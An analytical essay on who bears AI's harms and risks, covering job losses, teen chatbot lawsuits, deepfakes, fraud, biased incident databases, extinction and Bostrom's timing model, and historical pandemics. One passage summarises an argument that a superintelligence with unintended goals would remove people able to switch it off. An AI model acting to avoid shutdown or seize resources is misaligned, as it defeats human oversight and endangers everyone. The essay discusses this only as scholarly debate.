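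Among people without degrees, employment trends in AI-exposed jobs also differ greatly between men and women. The Pew Research Center scored occupations from 0 to 3.5 for exposure and compared employment in 2017–19 with 2023–26. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) reports that, overall, men's employment grew faster than women's in exposed jobs. According to *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026), each extra point of exposure was associated with a 9.5 percent fall in employment for women with a high school diploma or less and an 8.8 percent rise for men with the same education. Graduates of either sex saw no significant change. Pew did not establish that AI caused any of these differences, and the gains for less educated men involve few people, since most of these men work in jobs with little exposure,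 such as truck driving and construction.

Most exposed workers could probably find other work. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) counted 37.1 million highly exposed US workers and judged that 26.5 million of them were in occupations where people could generally change jobs. Another 6.1 million had little capacity to adapt because of low savings, age, narrow skills or a lack of local jobs, and 86 percent of these were women. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, put this group at only 3.3 million, so its size is uncertain, but in both estimates these workers are mainly in clerical and administrative jobs.

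The pattern by pay could also reverse. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, forecasts that more than 70 percent of declining employment over the next decade could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce. The forecast covers shops and warehouses as well as offices, and other kinds of automation as well as chatbots.

### Teenagers and chatbots

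Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, then discovered his relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. She sued, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. According to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, he had loved sports and done well at school, and when he began to withdraw, his family got him a tutor and a therapist. His family had resources that many others lack but still did not learn of the chatbot in time.

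NewsNation's *Google, chatbot start-up to settle teen suicide, self-harm lawsuits* reported that Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle five such cases, including one over the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta. Dawn noted that the companies did not disclose the terms. Fortune (2026) described similar lawsuits against OpenAI over a 16-year-old Californian and a 23-year-old graduate student. OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for the 16-year-old's death. None of the settlements establishes that a chatbot caused a death. The families who sue may also differ from those who cannot find the messages or hire a lawyer.

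In a four-week trial in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The people who spent the most time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, but even a small flaw in its answers could hurt a large number of people.

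The harm may still be unequal by income. In a Pew survey published in December 2025, 14 percent of American teenagers in households earning under $75,000 used Character.AI, compared with 7 percent in richer households. Richer teenagers were more likely to use ChatGPT. Character.AI has since banned minors. Nobody has shown that poorer teenagers suffer more harm, but the known lawsuits are too few to rule it out.

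### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fake nude or sexual image of a real person. Anyone can now make one from an ordinary photograph. The company Security Hero counted 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023 and found that 98 percent were pornographic. Of the people shown in the pornographic videos, 99 percent were women and 94 percent worked in entertainment. More than half were South Korean singers and actresses, who are generally not poor.

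Public websites over-represent celebrities among victims of sexual deepfakes, because pictures of schoolgirls usually circulate in their classmates' group chats. When the child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, about 6 percent said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. South Korean police recorded 527 victims of deepfake sex crimes from 2021 to 2023, about 60 percent of them teenagers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported in November 2025 that girls appeared in 94 percent of the illegal AI images it had found that year.

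The main divides are therefore sex and age. Money and fame don't prevent the harm, but they can shorten it. When sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024, the platform blocked searches for her name within days. Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, waited almost nine months for Snapchat to remove fake nudes of her, and a US senator had to intervene.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

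In 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Florida handed $15,000 to a courier after hearing what sounded like her daughter crying on the phone. Fraudsters also use this kind of impersonation against rich targets. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which every colleague was a deepfake.

Older Americans report losing far more money to internet crime than younger ones. In 2023, people over 60 reported losing $3.4 billion and people in their twenties about $361 million, according to the FBI, which did not then count AI-aided fraud separately. The two groups filed complaints at about the same rate per person, but the average loss was about $33,900 for people over 60 and $5,800 for people in their twenties.

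Whether older or younger complainants lost more relative to their savings depends on what counts as savings. The Federal Reserve put median household wealth in 2022 at about $410,000 for people aged 65 to 74 and $39,000 for those under 35. The average older complainant's loss equaled 8 percent of the median for that group, and the average younger one's equaled 15 percent. But much of the older group's wealth is in houses. Among households with a bank account, the median balance was $13,400 for ages 65 to 74 and $5,400 for those under 35, so the average loss was about two and a half times the median balance for older complainants and about equal to it for younger ones. These comparisons are rough, because a few huge losses raise the averages and the victims may not have had typical savings. They also leave out that young victims have decades to earn the money back.

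The FBI does not break these losses down by victims' wealth. Rich people are more rewarding targets, so a full count could show the same split as for natural disasters, with the rich losing the most money and the poor suffering the most hardship.

### How a harm gets onto a list

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public list of harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually by linking to a news article, and editors check it and group articles about the same event into one incident. The database held more than 1,000 incidents by September 2025, according to Grey and Segerie. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to search the news for incidents. Neither list is a representative sample of AI harms, because a harm usually has to make the news to be listed, and articles that are not in English are less likely to be included.

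For a harm to be recorded, somebody also has to learn that AI was involved. A tenant who receives a rejection letter may never find out that software scored her application. The wrongful arrests in the United States became known largely through lawyers, and the Dutch benefits scandal largely through persistent reporters and a lawyer for the parents. A victim in a country with few legal aid groups or independent newspapers is much less likely to appear in a database.

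Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used news coverage to study how concerns about AI vary around the world. They collected links to 1.2 million English-language articles from 2022 to 2024, and 163,314 remained after they filtered out most outlets. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could read only 42,853 of those, from 27 countries. A language model found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the readable articles and sorted the effects into categories.

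About half of the 16,312 articles mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception. African outlets mentioned these risks most often, in 55.6 percent of articles, and covered existential risk less than outlets in any other region. European and Middle Eastern outlets covered existential risk the most, in about 9 percent of articles. Middle Eastern outlets also wrote about dangerous or abusive content more often than outlets elsewhere, in 15.6 percent of articles, compared with 6.2 percent in Asia.

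These differences are weak evidence about who suffers. Allaham and colleagues counted predictions as well as events, so they measured what editors chose to print. Readers of English-language newspapers in Africa and Asia are often richer and better educated than the rest of their country. South America was not among the six regions. The language model also put about 15 percent of a test sample into a clearly wrong category.

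Reporters' circumstances affect coverage in rich countries too. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) points out that white-collar workers are over-represented among the people who write and read economic news. Their core industries account for only about 22 percent of US jobs. As a result, a slump in office hiring will get more attention than an equally bad slump in warehouse hiring.

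### Which way the errors run

Under-reporting can reverse the apparent pattern of harm. Suppose a faulty program harms 5 of 100 wealthy people and 90 of 900 others, so that the others are harmed at twice the rate. If the news covers 3 of the 5 wealthy victims but only 3 of the 90 other victims, a database built from news reports will contain three cases from each group. Someone who calculated rates from it would conclude that the wealthy were harmed at nine times the rate of the others.

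Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, compared fraud complaints with lists of victims from the agency's legal cases. He found that people in heavily Black and Hispanic areas complained less often relative to how often companies had cheated them. Figures based on complaints, such as the FBI's, therefore probably understate their losses.

Other errors exaggerate one divide by leaving out the others. American discrimination law generally covers race and sex but not poverty, which gives lawyers a reason to look for racial gaps. Face recognition tests cannot compare people by income because the photos don't include income data. A researcher who has only racial data could mistake a gap between rich and poor for a racial one, or miss that poor white people are harmed too. Seo and Chung argue in *When AI Met Gender* that most research on jobs compares occupations, education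 levels or ages and assumes that sex makes no difference.

The best evidence for the first step comes from studies that don't rely on anyone complaining. Obermeyer's team had the records of every patient in its study, and auditors who submit matched résumés know how many they sent, so both can measure how often a harm occurs. Lists of arrests, lawsuits and news reports can prove that a harm occurs and show how, but they are a poor guide to who suffers it most.

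### A corrected first step

The evidence supports different inequalities for different harms:

| Harm | Whom it reaches at a higher rate | Whom it hurts more |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Black people, in the known US cases | People who cannot afford bail or a lawyer |
| False accusations of benefit fraud | Poor people and, in the Dutch case, foreigners | Families without savings |
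| Trauma from data work | Outsourced moderators and labellers | Workers with little medical cover |
| Pollution from electricity for data centres | People downwind of fossil-fuel plants | People who are already ill |
| Poor answers from chatbots | Speakers of languages with little training data | People who have no other source of advice |
| Lost office jobs | Young workers and perhaps women without degrees | Clerical workers with few savings or local jobs |
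| Dependence on chatbots | Heavy users, with no clear pattern by income | Probably people already in distress |
| Sexual deepfakes | Women and girls | Victims who cannot get the images removed |
| Fraud | No clear pattern by wealth | People with few savings, and older people who cannot earn the money back |

Many of AI's present harms fall at a higher rate on people with less power, but their disadvantage may come from race, sex, age, language, income, occupation or where they live. Poverty does not always make a person more likely to be harmed, but it more consistently makes the harm worse and recovery slower.

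## Extinction: is an equal death an equal burden?

The critics' second step is to claim that catastrophic risk falls on everyone, including the privileged. For extinction this is true by definition, since a catastrophe that even a few rich people survived would not be extinction. The claim is substantive only if AI could kill everyone, including people who can spend a fortune on staying alive.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence could kill everyone. They expect it to end up with goals that its makers did not intend. It would then have reason to get rid of people who might switch it off or build a rival, and it might use up the land and energy that people need without bearing them any ill will. Wealth protects people from most disasters because it buys distance, strong walls, doctors and food, but these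 would be little use against an opponent that plans better than any human. If the AI had ruined the air or the climate, people in bunkers would die once their supplies ran out, even if it never looked for them. They might live five years longer than everyone else, but those years would be bleak.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks it far from certain that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Money could matter a great deal in a catastrophe with survivors. But if everyone dies, everyone's chance of death is the same, so the rate ratio is 1, and everyone loses all they have. People could still differ in how much life they lose, what they stood to gain from the gamble on superintelligence, and whether they agreed to it.

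### The dead and their lost years

In an extinction, about 83 percent of the dead would be from low- and middle-income countries. These countries had 6.79 billion of the world's 8.22 billion people in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries* and *Population, Total for World*. Countries are classified by average income, and those above $14,375 a person count as high-income, as Our World in Data explains, so the 83 percent includes rich people in Mumbai and leaves out poor people in Memphis.

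Counting deaths gives a child's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's. Counting lost years instead requires knowing how old people are and how long they could otherwise expect to live. The median age is 19.5 in Africa, 43.1 in Europe and 38.9 in North America, according to Mundo da Informação's *Idade média da População por Continente* (2026). Life expectancy at birth in 2024 was 64 years in Africa, 79 in Europe and 80 in North America, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy in Africa is lower than on other continents*.

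Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth underestimates their remaining years, because the figure at birth includes deaths at ages the person has already passed. For 2020, Statistics Norway's *Life expectancy* gives Norwegian men 81.5 years at birth and 23.9 more years at age 60, where subtraction would give 21.5. At 20 the correction is only 0.4 years. It is much larger in Africa, where more children die. The estimates below include this correction and assume that death rates stay as they are.

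| Region | Median age | Years lost at the median age | Years lost at 20 | Years lost at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 | about 50 | about 50 | about 17 |
| Europe | 43.1 | about 38 | about 60 | about 23 |
| United States and Canada | 38.9 | about 42 | about 60 | about 24 |

A 20-year-old African would lose about 10 fewer years of life than a European or American of the same age. But Africans are so much younger that the typical African would lose about 12 more years than the typical European. The exact correction doesn't change this order, because plain subtraction, which underestimates the years lost, already puts the median African's loss at 44.5 years. Half of all Africans would die before turning 20, while half of all Europeans would have lived at least 43 years.

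But lost years are an awkward measure of the burden, because they make the death of a 20-year-old in Lagos a smaller loss than the death of a 20-year-old in Chicago. The Nigerian would probably have died sooner anyway. Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026* puts life expectancy at birth at 55.0 years in Nigeria, the lowest in the world, and 79.8 in the United States. It seems perverse to count somebody's death for less because poverty and bad hospitals would have shortened their life. If the burden depends instead on how little life a person has had, the two 20-year-olds bear the same burden, and Africa has more people who would die young.

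### Who runs the gamble and who profits

A few companies, using their investors' money, decide whether to create a danger that everyone would share. If a company with 5,000 employees caused human extinction, fewer than one in a million of the dead would be its staff.

If the technology succeeds, those employees and investors could become extremely rich. Everyone else's gains are uncertain, but the present world economy gives some idea of how unequal the result could be. High-income countries had 15.7 percent of the world's people in 2022 and 60.8 percent of its economic output, according to slides by the World Bank's chief economist (Gill, 2025). If the gains from AI followed the same pattern, the average person in those countries would get about eight times as much as the average person elsewhere, and more than 50 times as much as the average person in a low-income country. Profits would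 probably be even more concentrated, because far fewer people own shares in AI companies than earn an income.

Executives of AI companies would die in an extinction too, but this restrains them less than one would hope. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of deploying a superintelligence with the other risks humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even more. A selfish person who hopes for a much longer life weighs that hope only against their own death, not against the other eight billion deaths or the loss of future generations.

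However, the benefits at stake include more than profit. A cure for malaria, for example, would benefit Africans most, no matter who owned the patent, provided they could get it.

### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom uses such benefits to argue that delay is dangerous too. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, many from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might be able to prevent most of these deaths.

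His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

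which holds for any chance of extinction below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

These are comparisons with never building it. Waiting can be better when safety work reduces the danger over time. In a version that discounts future years by 3 percent annually, the best delay is 2.6 years if the extinction risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 11.3 years. Bostrom tentatively advises reaching the capability quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before using it fully.

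He adds that the best date differs between people. The old and the ill may not survive a delay, and poor people have less to lose and could gain a much better life. Other things being equal, both groups should want superintelligence sooner than young, healthy and comfortable people do. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore move faster. This reverses the critics' argument, because caution about extinction becomes a preference of people who lose less by waiting.

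Bostrom anticipates the objection that poor countries have younger populations, whose members have more years to lose. He answers that people in rich countries still have more years left on average. This does not appear to hold for Africa. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, the same formula would justify a risk of up to 29 percent for an African of median age and up to 34 percent for a European of median age. Many of the people who cannot wait also live in rich countries. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) reports that 21 percent of Europeans were 65 or older in 2025, a higher share than in any other region.

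His argument works better for people of the same age. With the same 20-year gain, a 60-year-old African should accept a risk of up to 54 percent and a 60-year-old European up to 47 percent. The quality of poor people's lives might also improve more, which could outweigh the difference in age. But all these calculations assume the benefits reach everyone.

Suppose two people each have 40 years left, the chance of extinction is 20 percent, and success brings a treatment that adds 20 years. The gamble raises expected remaining life to 48 years (80 percent of 60) for the person sure to get the treatment, but lowers it to 32 (80 percent of 40) for the person who will never get it. That second person would need at least a 50 percent chance of treatment to avoid losing expected years. Patients in rich countries began to receive effective combinations of HIV drugs in 1996, but a decade later most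 Africans who needed them still had none. A superintelligence might make medicine so cheap that such delays disappeared, but Bostrom doesn't argue for this, and he leaves the question of who would profit outside the paper's scope.

### The patient's consent

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected to the comparison with surgery. A surgeon asks the patient, but Bostrom's calculation leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a planner choose the date. Kulveit pointed out that people want things not captured by a count of healthy years, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they can understand. Another commenter complained that the choice of moral view determines the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival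 on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and did not endorse it as the whole truth. He agreed that the patient in his comparison makes the final decision, and said that analyzing the options can inform a choice no matter who should make it. He also expected that the processes that determine the outcome would not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate".

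That forecast is realistic, but accepting it means accepting much of the critics' complaint. Nobody has asked the 6.8 billion people outside the high-income countries whether they accept the operation. Their consent would be hard to get for any policy, including a slowdown. A woman with an incurable cancer might reasonably object if governments delayed a technology that could have saved her. So the lack of consent doesn't show that the companies should stop, but it gives people on both sides a claim to take part in the decision and counts against leaving it to those who expect to profit.

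### From "everyone" to "the privileged"

A measure that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent 8.2 million deaths in expectation, about 6.8 million of them in low- and middle-income countries. People in those countries would benefit just as much if the person behind the measure were a billionaire acting only to save himself.

The second step therefore cannot show that extinction is a privileged person's concern. If the danger reaches everyone, poor people have as much reason as rich people to want it prevented. The shared danger could explain why rich people care about extinction at all, but only some difference between the two groups could explain why they care more than poor people do.

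One candidate is how safe people's lives are otherwise. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1 percent a year. A healthy young adult in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying from everything else, so AI would be the most likely cause of death. For someone who already has a 1 percent chance of dying each year from other causes, AI would account for only about a tenth of the danger. That person could sensibly worry more about unsafe water or a violent neighbour. This is the most plausible way to connect step 2 with privilege. But AI adds the same 0.1 percentage points to both people's risk, so if reducing it cost the same for both, the benefit per dollar would be the same.

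The critics' best answer is that they were never denying any of this. Whittaker's objection to threats that count only once they reach "the most privileged person" is about which dangers society treats as emergencies. One can test it by imagining an AI that would kill everyone in low- and middle-income countries and spare the rest. It would cause 83 percent as many deaths as extinction. If governments and companies would respond with much less than 83 percent of the urgency, they are giving some deaths extra weight because of who dies. (Someone who cares about humanity's long-term future has a separate reason to treat extinction as worse, since survivors can have descendants.)

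Nobody can run this test, but the history of malaria makes the suspicion reasonable. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, and rich countries' governments have never treated it as they would a disease that killed their own children on that scale. The suspicion fits some people worried about AI much less well. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety research, has also given hundreds of millions of dollars to fight malaria and other diseases of the poor.

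The complaint about who decides still holds even if everyone gives extinction its proper weight. Governments could reduce the danger by banning superintelligence, licensing a few companies to build it, or making every company slow down. Licensing might protect the incumbents' profits, and a long delay would hurt the old and the ill most. People who fully agree about the danger can still disagree about which of these drawbacks to accept. The African AI safety institute that Segun and colleagues want would give Africans more say in that choice without making extinction a lower priority.

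## Who died and who lost in past catastrophes

Extinction would kill everyone, but every catastrophe in recorded history has left survivors. Historians have used death registers, wage books and tax rolls from these catastrophes to find out who was more likely to die and who ended up richer or poorer. A plague can kill poor people at a higher rate than rich people and still raise the wages of the poor people who survive.

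### The 1918 influenza

The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed at least 20 million people and possibly as many as 100 million, many of them young adults. Doctors had no antibiotics and no working flu vaccine, so money could buy little treatment. According to *1918 pandemic morbidity*, scholars writing between 1970 and 2000 claimed that the pandemic had infected and killed all classes equally.

Death rates in the 1918 influenza pandemic varied widely from place to place. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) calculated excess deaths, those above the number expected without the pandemic, wherever good records survived. They then tested how closely these deaths tracked income per head and distance from the equator. CIDRAP News' *Study* (2006) reports that the data covered 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces. Excess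 deaths ranged from 0.25 percent of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8 percent in India's Central Provinces and Berar, a 31-fold difference. Chandra and Kassens-Noor (2014), in *The evolution of pandemic influenza*, put India's deaths at 10 to 20 million, out of 20 to 50 million worldwide.

Income explained about half of the variance in mortality, and latitude made no significant difference. Income 10 percent higher went with mortality 9 to 10 percent lower, so a place twice as rich as another would typically have lost about half as large a share of its people. Murray and colleagues thought that better nutrition, fewer other illnesses and basic nursing explained most of the income effect.

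They then estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96 percent of them in the developing world. Since rich countries had roughly 15 percent of the world's population, the death rate elsewhere would have been four or five times as high.

Other experts thought the forecast underestimated the danger to rich countries. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, called it perhaps rather optimistic to assume that the developed world's death rate would be only a third of what it was in 1918. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota pointed out that rich countries depended on just-in-time deliveries, had almost no spare hospital capacity and made about 80 percent of their medicines abroad. If trade stopped, he argued, people who knew how to grow their own food might cope better than people who had always bought it.

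### Class differences within countries

In influenza pandemics, death rates differed much less between classes within a country than between rich and poor countries. *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics* describes a Norwegian study in which the most deprived class had an influenza death rate 49 percent higher than the most advantaged class. In the United States, cities with the most illiterate residents had about 21 more excess deaths per 10,000 people than cities with the fewest. Another study found the highest excess mortality among low-skilled workers and slightly lower excess mortality among unskilled workers, so mortality did not rise with every step down the social scale.

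*The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* (Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg, 2021) combined 46 estimates from 35 studies of the 1918 and 2009 pandemics. The odds of a bad outcome were 1.4 times as high for people of the lowest status as for those of the highest. This difference is small compared with the gap between Wisconsin and central India.

The evidence on who caught the 1918 flu is mixed. A survey of nine US cities that autumn found more illness among the poor and in crowded homes, while studies of five English cities found no link with crowding. *1918 pandemic morbidity* suggests one reason for the disagreement: the first wave mainly struck the poor and the second mainly struck the rich. People who caught the milder virus in the summer may have been immune by autumn. A study that combines the waves can therefore miss a large class difference in each.

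### COVID-19 and the age of populations

Murray and colleagues predicted that the burden of the next influenza pandemic would fall overwhelmingly on the developing world, however lethal the virus. COVID-19 is a different disease, so it only partly tests this prediction. The World Health Organization (WHO) broke down its estimate of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by countries' income in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). The last two columns of the table use rounded World Bank population figures.

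| Countries | Share of excess deaths | Share of world population | Excess deaths per 1,000 people over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 15% | 16% | 1.8 |
| Upper-middle-income | 28% | 32% | 1.7 |
| Lower-middle-income | 53% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low-income | 4% | 9% | 0.8 |

High-income countries therefore lost people at almost the same rate as the rest of the world, and at about twice the rate of the poorest countries. The figure for upper-middle-income countries is low partly because China kept the virus out of most of the country until the end of 2021.

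*Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* pooled results from 79 countries and found a wider gap, with 150 excess deaths per 100,000 people in upper-middle-income countries and 76 in high-income ones. Averaging across countries gives small, badly hit countries more weight than weighting by population would. Neither method shows death rates rising steadily from rich countries to poor ones. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* found the highest regional rate in central and eastern Europe and central Asia, and the highest national rate in Bulgaria, a member of the European Union.

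The figures for the poorest countries are also uncertain. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) explain in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that only six of the 47 countries in WHO's African region had monthly death counts for the pandemic. They estimated the missing counts from data such as lockdown rules, test results and diabetes rates.

But undercounting is unlikely to be the main reason for the small gap. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and poor countries have few of them. Msemburi and colleagues note that Iran and Germany have populations of about the same size, but Germany had nearly two and a half times as many deaths in a normal year. *Assessing the Burden of COVID-19 in Developing Countries* (2022), by Andrew Levin and colleagues, compared infected people of the same age and found that the risk of death was about twice as high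 in developing countries. Older people there had also caught the virus about as often as younger people, while in many rich countries they had caught it less often.

So people in poorer countries were more exposed at the ages when the virus was dangerous, and also more vulnerable. Total deaths didn't show this because their populations were younger. Being young would not protect them from a hazard that killed young adults, as the 1918 virus did.

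### Race in the United States

In 2020, the age-adjusted US death rate from COVID-19 per 100,000 people was about 188 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 164 for Hispanic people, 151 for Black people, 73 for white people and 67 for Asian people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adjusted the rates to show what they would be if every group had the same mix of old and young. On this measure, Black Americans died at about 2.1 times the rate of white Americans.

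Most of that difference came from exposure. A 2021 review of early US studies by Katherine Mackey and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic people were more likely than white people to catch the virus and to die of it, but no more likely to die once in hospital. Equal hospital care therefore could not have closed the gap. Many Black and Hispanic people had jobs they could not do from home, or lived with relatives who did.

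The gap did not last. The Washington Post reported in October 2022 that white Americans had died at a higher age-adjusted rate than Black Americans for parts of the previous year. Vaccines were free by then, but many white conservatives had refused them despite the access their privilege gave them.

### Who got the vaccines

Access to vaccines made a large difference between countries. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented about 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year. Rich countries had bought most of the early doses.

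*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* used a model of the epidemic in 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries to estimate how many people died because of unequal vaccination. The model first reproduced what had happened in each country, then replaced the actual pace of vaccination with the daily rate per person in selected rich countries. The faster pace would have prevented between 54 and 94 percent of deaths, depending on the country. In another scenario, each country received no more doses than it actually had, but got them as early as rich countries did. This would have prevented between 6 and 50 percent of deaths.

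The higher figures assume that clinics could have given injections as fast as clinics in rich countries did and that people would have come for them, so they are probably closer to an upper limit than to a likely outcome. The result for earlier delivery is easier to believe, because delivering doses earlier would not have required extra ones.

Rich countries could have shared more vaccines without many more deaths at home, but they chose not to. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* simulated 152 countries and found that sharing could greatly reduce deaths in poorer countries, with limited increases in some donor countries. This held only if donors still vaccinated their own most vulnerable people in good time and kept restrictions such as lockdowns for longer.

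Recovery from COVID-19 has not followed income either. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* raises the estimate of excess deaths for 2020–23 to 22.1 million. It finds that the Americas suffered most, and that life expectancy has returned to or passed its pre-pandemic level in many lower-income regions but not yet in many richer countries.

### The Black Death and the price of labour

The Black Death, an outbreak of plague, killed about half the people of Europe and the Mediterranean between 1347 and 1352. The economic historian Guido Alfani writes in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times* that scholars usually regard it as the best example of a disease that struck rich and poor alike. Skeletons show that frail people died more often, but frailty depended more on age than on class. Some evidence suggests that people at the very top of society were somewhat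 protected. The historian John Hatcher cited estimates that about 27 percent of the English king's direct tenants died, compared with 40 percent or more of parish priests and of peasants on many manors.

The economic effects favoured the poor who survived. Alfani explains this with a simple model of a farming economy in which output depends on land (R), workers (L) and technology (A):

output = A × R^α × L^β, where α + β = 1

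If competition pays workers and landowners what one more worker or one more acre would add to output, then

rent ÷ wage = (α ÷ β) × (L ÷ R)

Plague kills workers but leaves the land intact, so if half the workers die, rents fall by half relative to wages. If α and β, the exponents on land and labour in the production function, are both one half, wages rise by 41 percent and rent per acre falls by 29 percent. Landowners lose income, while surviving labourers can afford more bread.

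Inheritance also spread wealth. Most of Europe divided a dead person's property among several heirs, and many of them sold land they could not farm, which labourers with higher wages could then buy cheaply. The effect appears in the tax records of Prato, in Tuscany, where the Gini index of wealth fell from 0.703 in 1325 to 0.487 in 1356. The index runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one household owns everything. *Pandemics and inequality* (Alfani, 2020) reports that the richest tenth across Italy lost 15 to 20 percent of all wealth to everyone else and did not regain that share for about three hundred years. In England, the share of households too poor to afford a respectable standard of living fell from 41 percent in 1290 to 22 percent in 1381.

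*Paradoxes of Inequality in Renaissance Italy* describes how artisans lost political influence as their economic position improved. The survivors' gains also did not compensate the labourers who had died.

### Scheidel's levellers and Alfani's exceptions

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that over thousands of years, peace and stability have favoured inequality and only violent ruptures have greatly reduced it. A passage quoted in *Stability vs. Equality?* lists four kinds of rupture: mass-mobilization wars, transformative revolutions, state failure and lethal pandemics. After the Black Death, he notes, English landlords' income fell by 20 to 30 percent in the first half of the fifteenth century, and three-quarters of noble families had no heirs within two generations.

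Alfani agrees that catastrophes can reduce inequality but replies that very few pandemics did. In 1629–30, plague killed 30 to 35 percent of northern Italy's population. An estimated 59 percent died in Padua and 62 percent in Verona, yet wealth inequality kept rising in both cities. Inequality followed much the same path in Cherasco, which the plague never reached. Ivrea's unusually frequent tax records show that inequality there fell briefly during the epidemic but was already higher than before by 1632.

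One reason is that rich families, after repeated plagues, had adopted legal devices such as the *fideicommissum*, which passed an estate whole from one generation to the next, so mass death no longer broke up large fortunes. Wages also failed to rise in Milan, although 46 percent of its people had died. Alfani suggests that the plague damaged production by killing skilled craftsmen and the merchants who organized industry, and that surviving investors moved their money into land, so employers needed fewer labourers. He admits that much of this explanation is hypothetical.

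Poor people had also become more likely to die. In London between 1560 and 1665, plague usually started in the poorest parishes, and people in the richest parishes were less likely to die of it. In the Italian town of Nonantola in 1630, the risk of death rose with the number of people sharing a home. Officials made this worse by expelling beggars or shutting the poor into crowded isolation hospitals. But high-ranking people died too, and the plague of 1656–57 killed 40 percent of the members of Genoa's governing councils.

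A high death rate among the poor can look like progress in the statistics. In the Republic of Venice, the share of households without property fell from 3.9 percent in 1600 to 2.3 percent in 1650. Neither wages nor inheritances had improved much for the poor, so Alfani thinks that many of these households died rather than rose out of poverty.

The Black Death did not reduce inequality everywhere. In Spain, which already had plenty of land and few people, the plague damaged trade and towns, and income inequality grew for about four decades. In sixteenth-century Mexico, where epidemics after the Spanish conquest may have killed more than 80 percent of the population, wages stayed flat because the colonizers forced people to work.

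These cases are stronger evidence against the popular belief that a catastrophe will greatly reduce inequality than against Scheidel's claim that only a catastrophe can. Scheidel himself blames forced labour for the flat wages in Mexico. But Alfani's evidence shows that laws and institutions can determine whether inequality falls, even when a third of the population dies.

### Collapses that hurt the rulers most

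Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge goes further than Scheidel in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a study of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He calls states and empires built on domination "Goliaths" and argues that inequality and status-seeking elites make them fragile. Carrington reports in *‘Self-termination is most likely’* that Kemp finds past collapses often improved ordinary people's lives. The Tyee (2025) recounts that when the palace states of the eastern Mediterranean fell around 1200 BCE, Greece lost its script but developed the oral poetry that became the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*. Kings, priests and warriors lost the most because they had held power.

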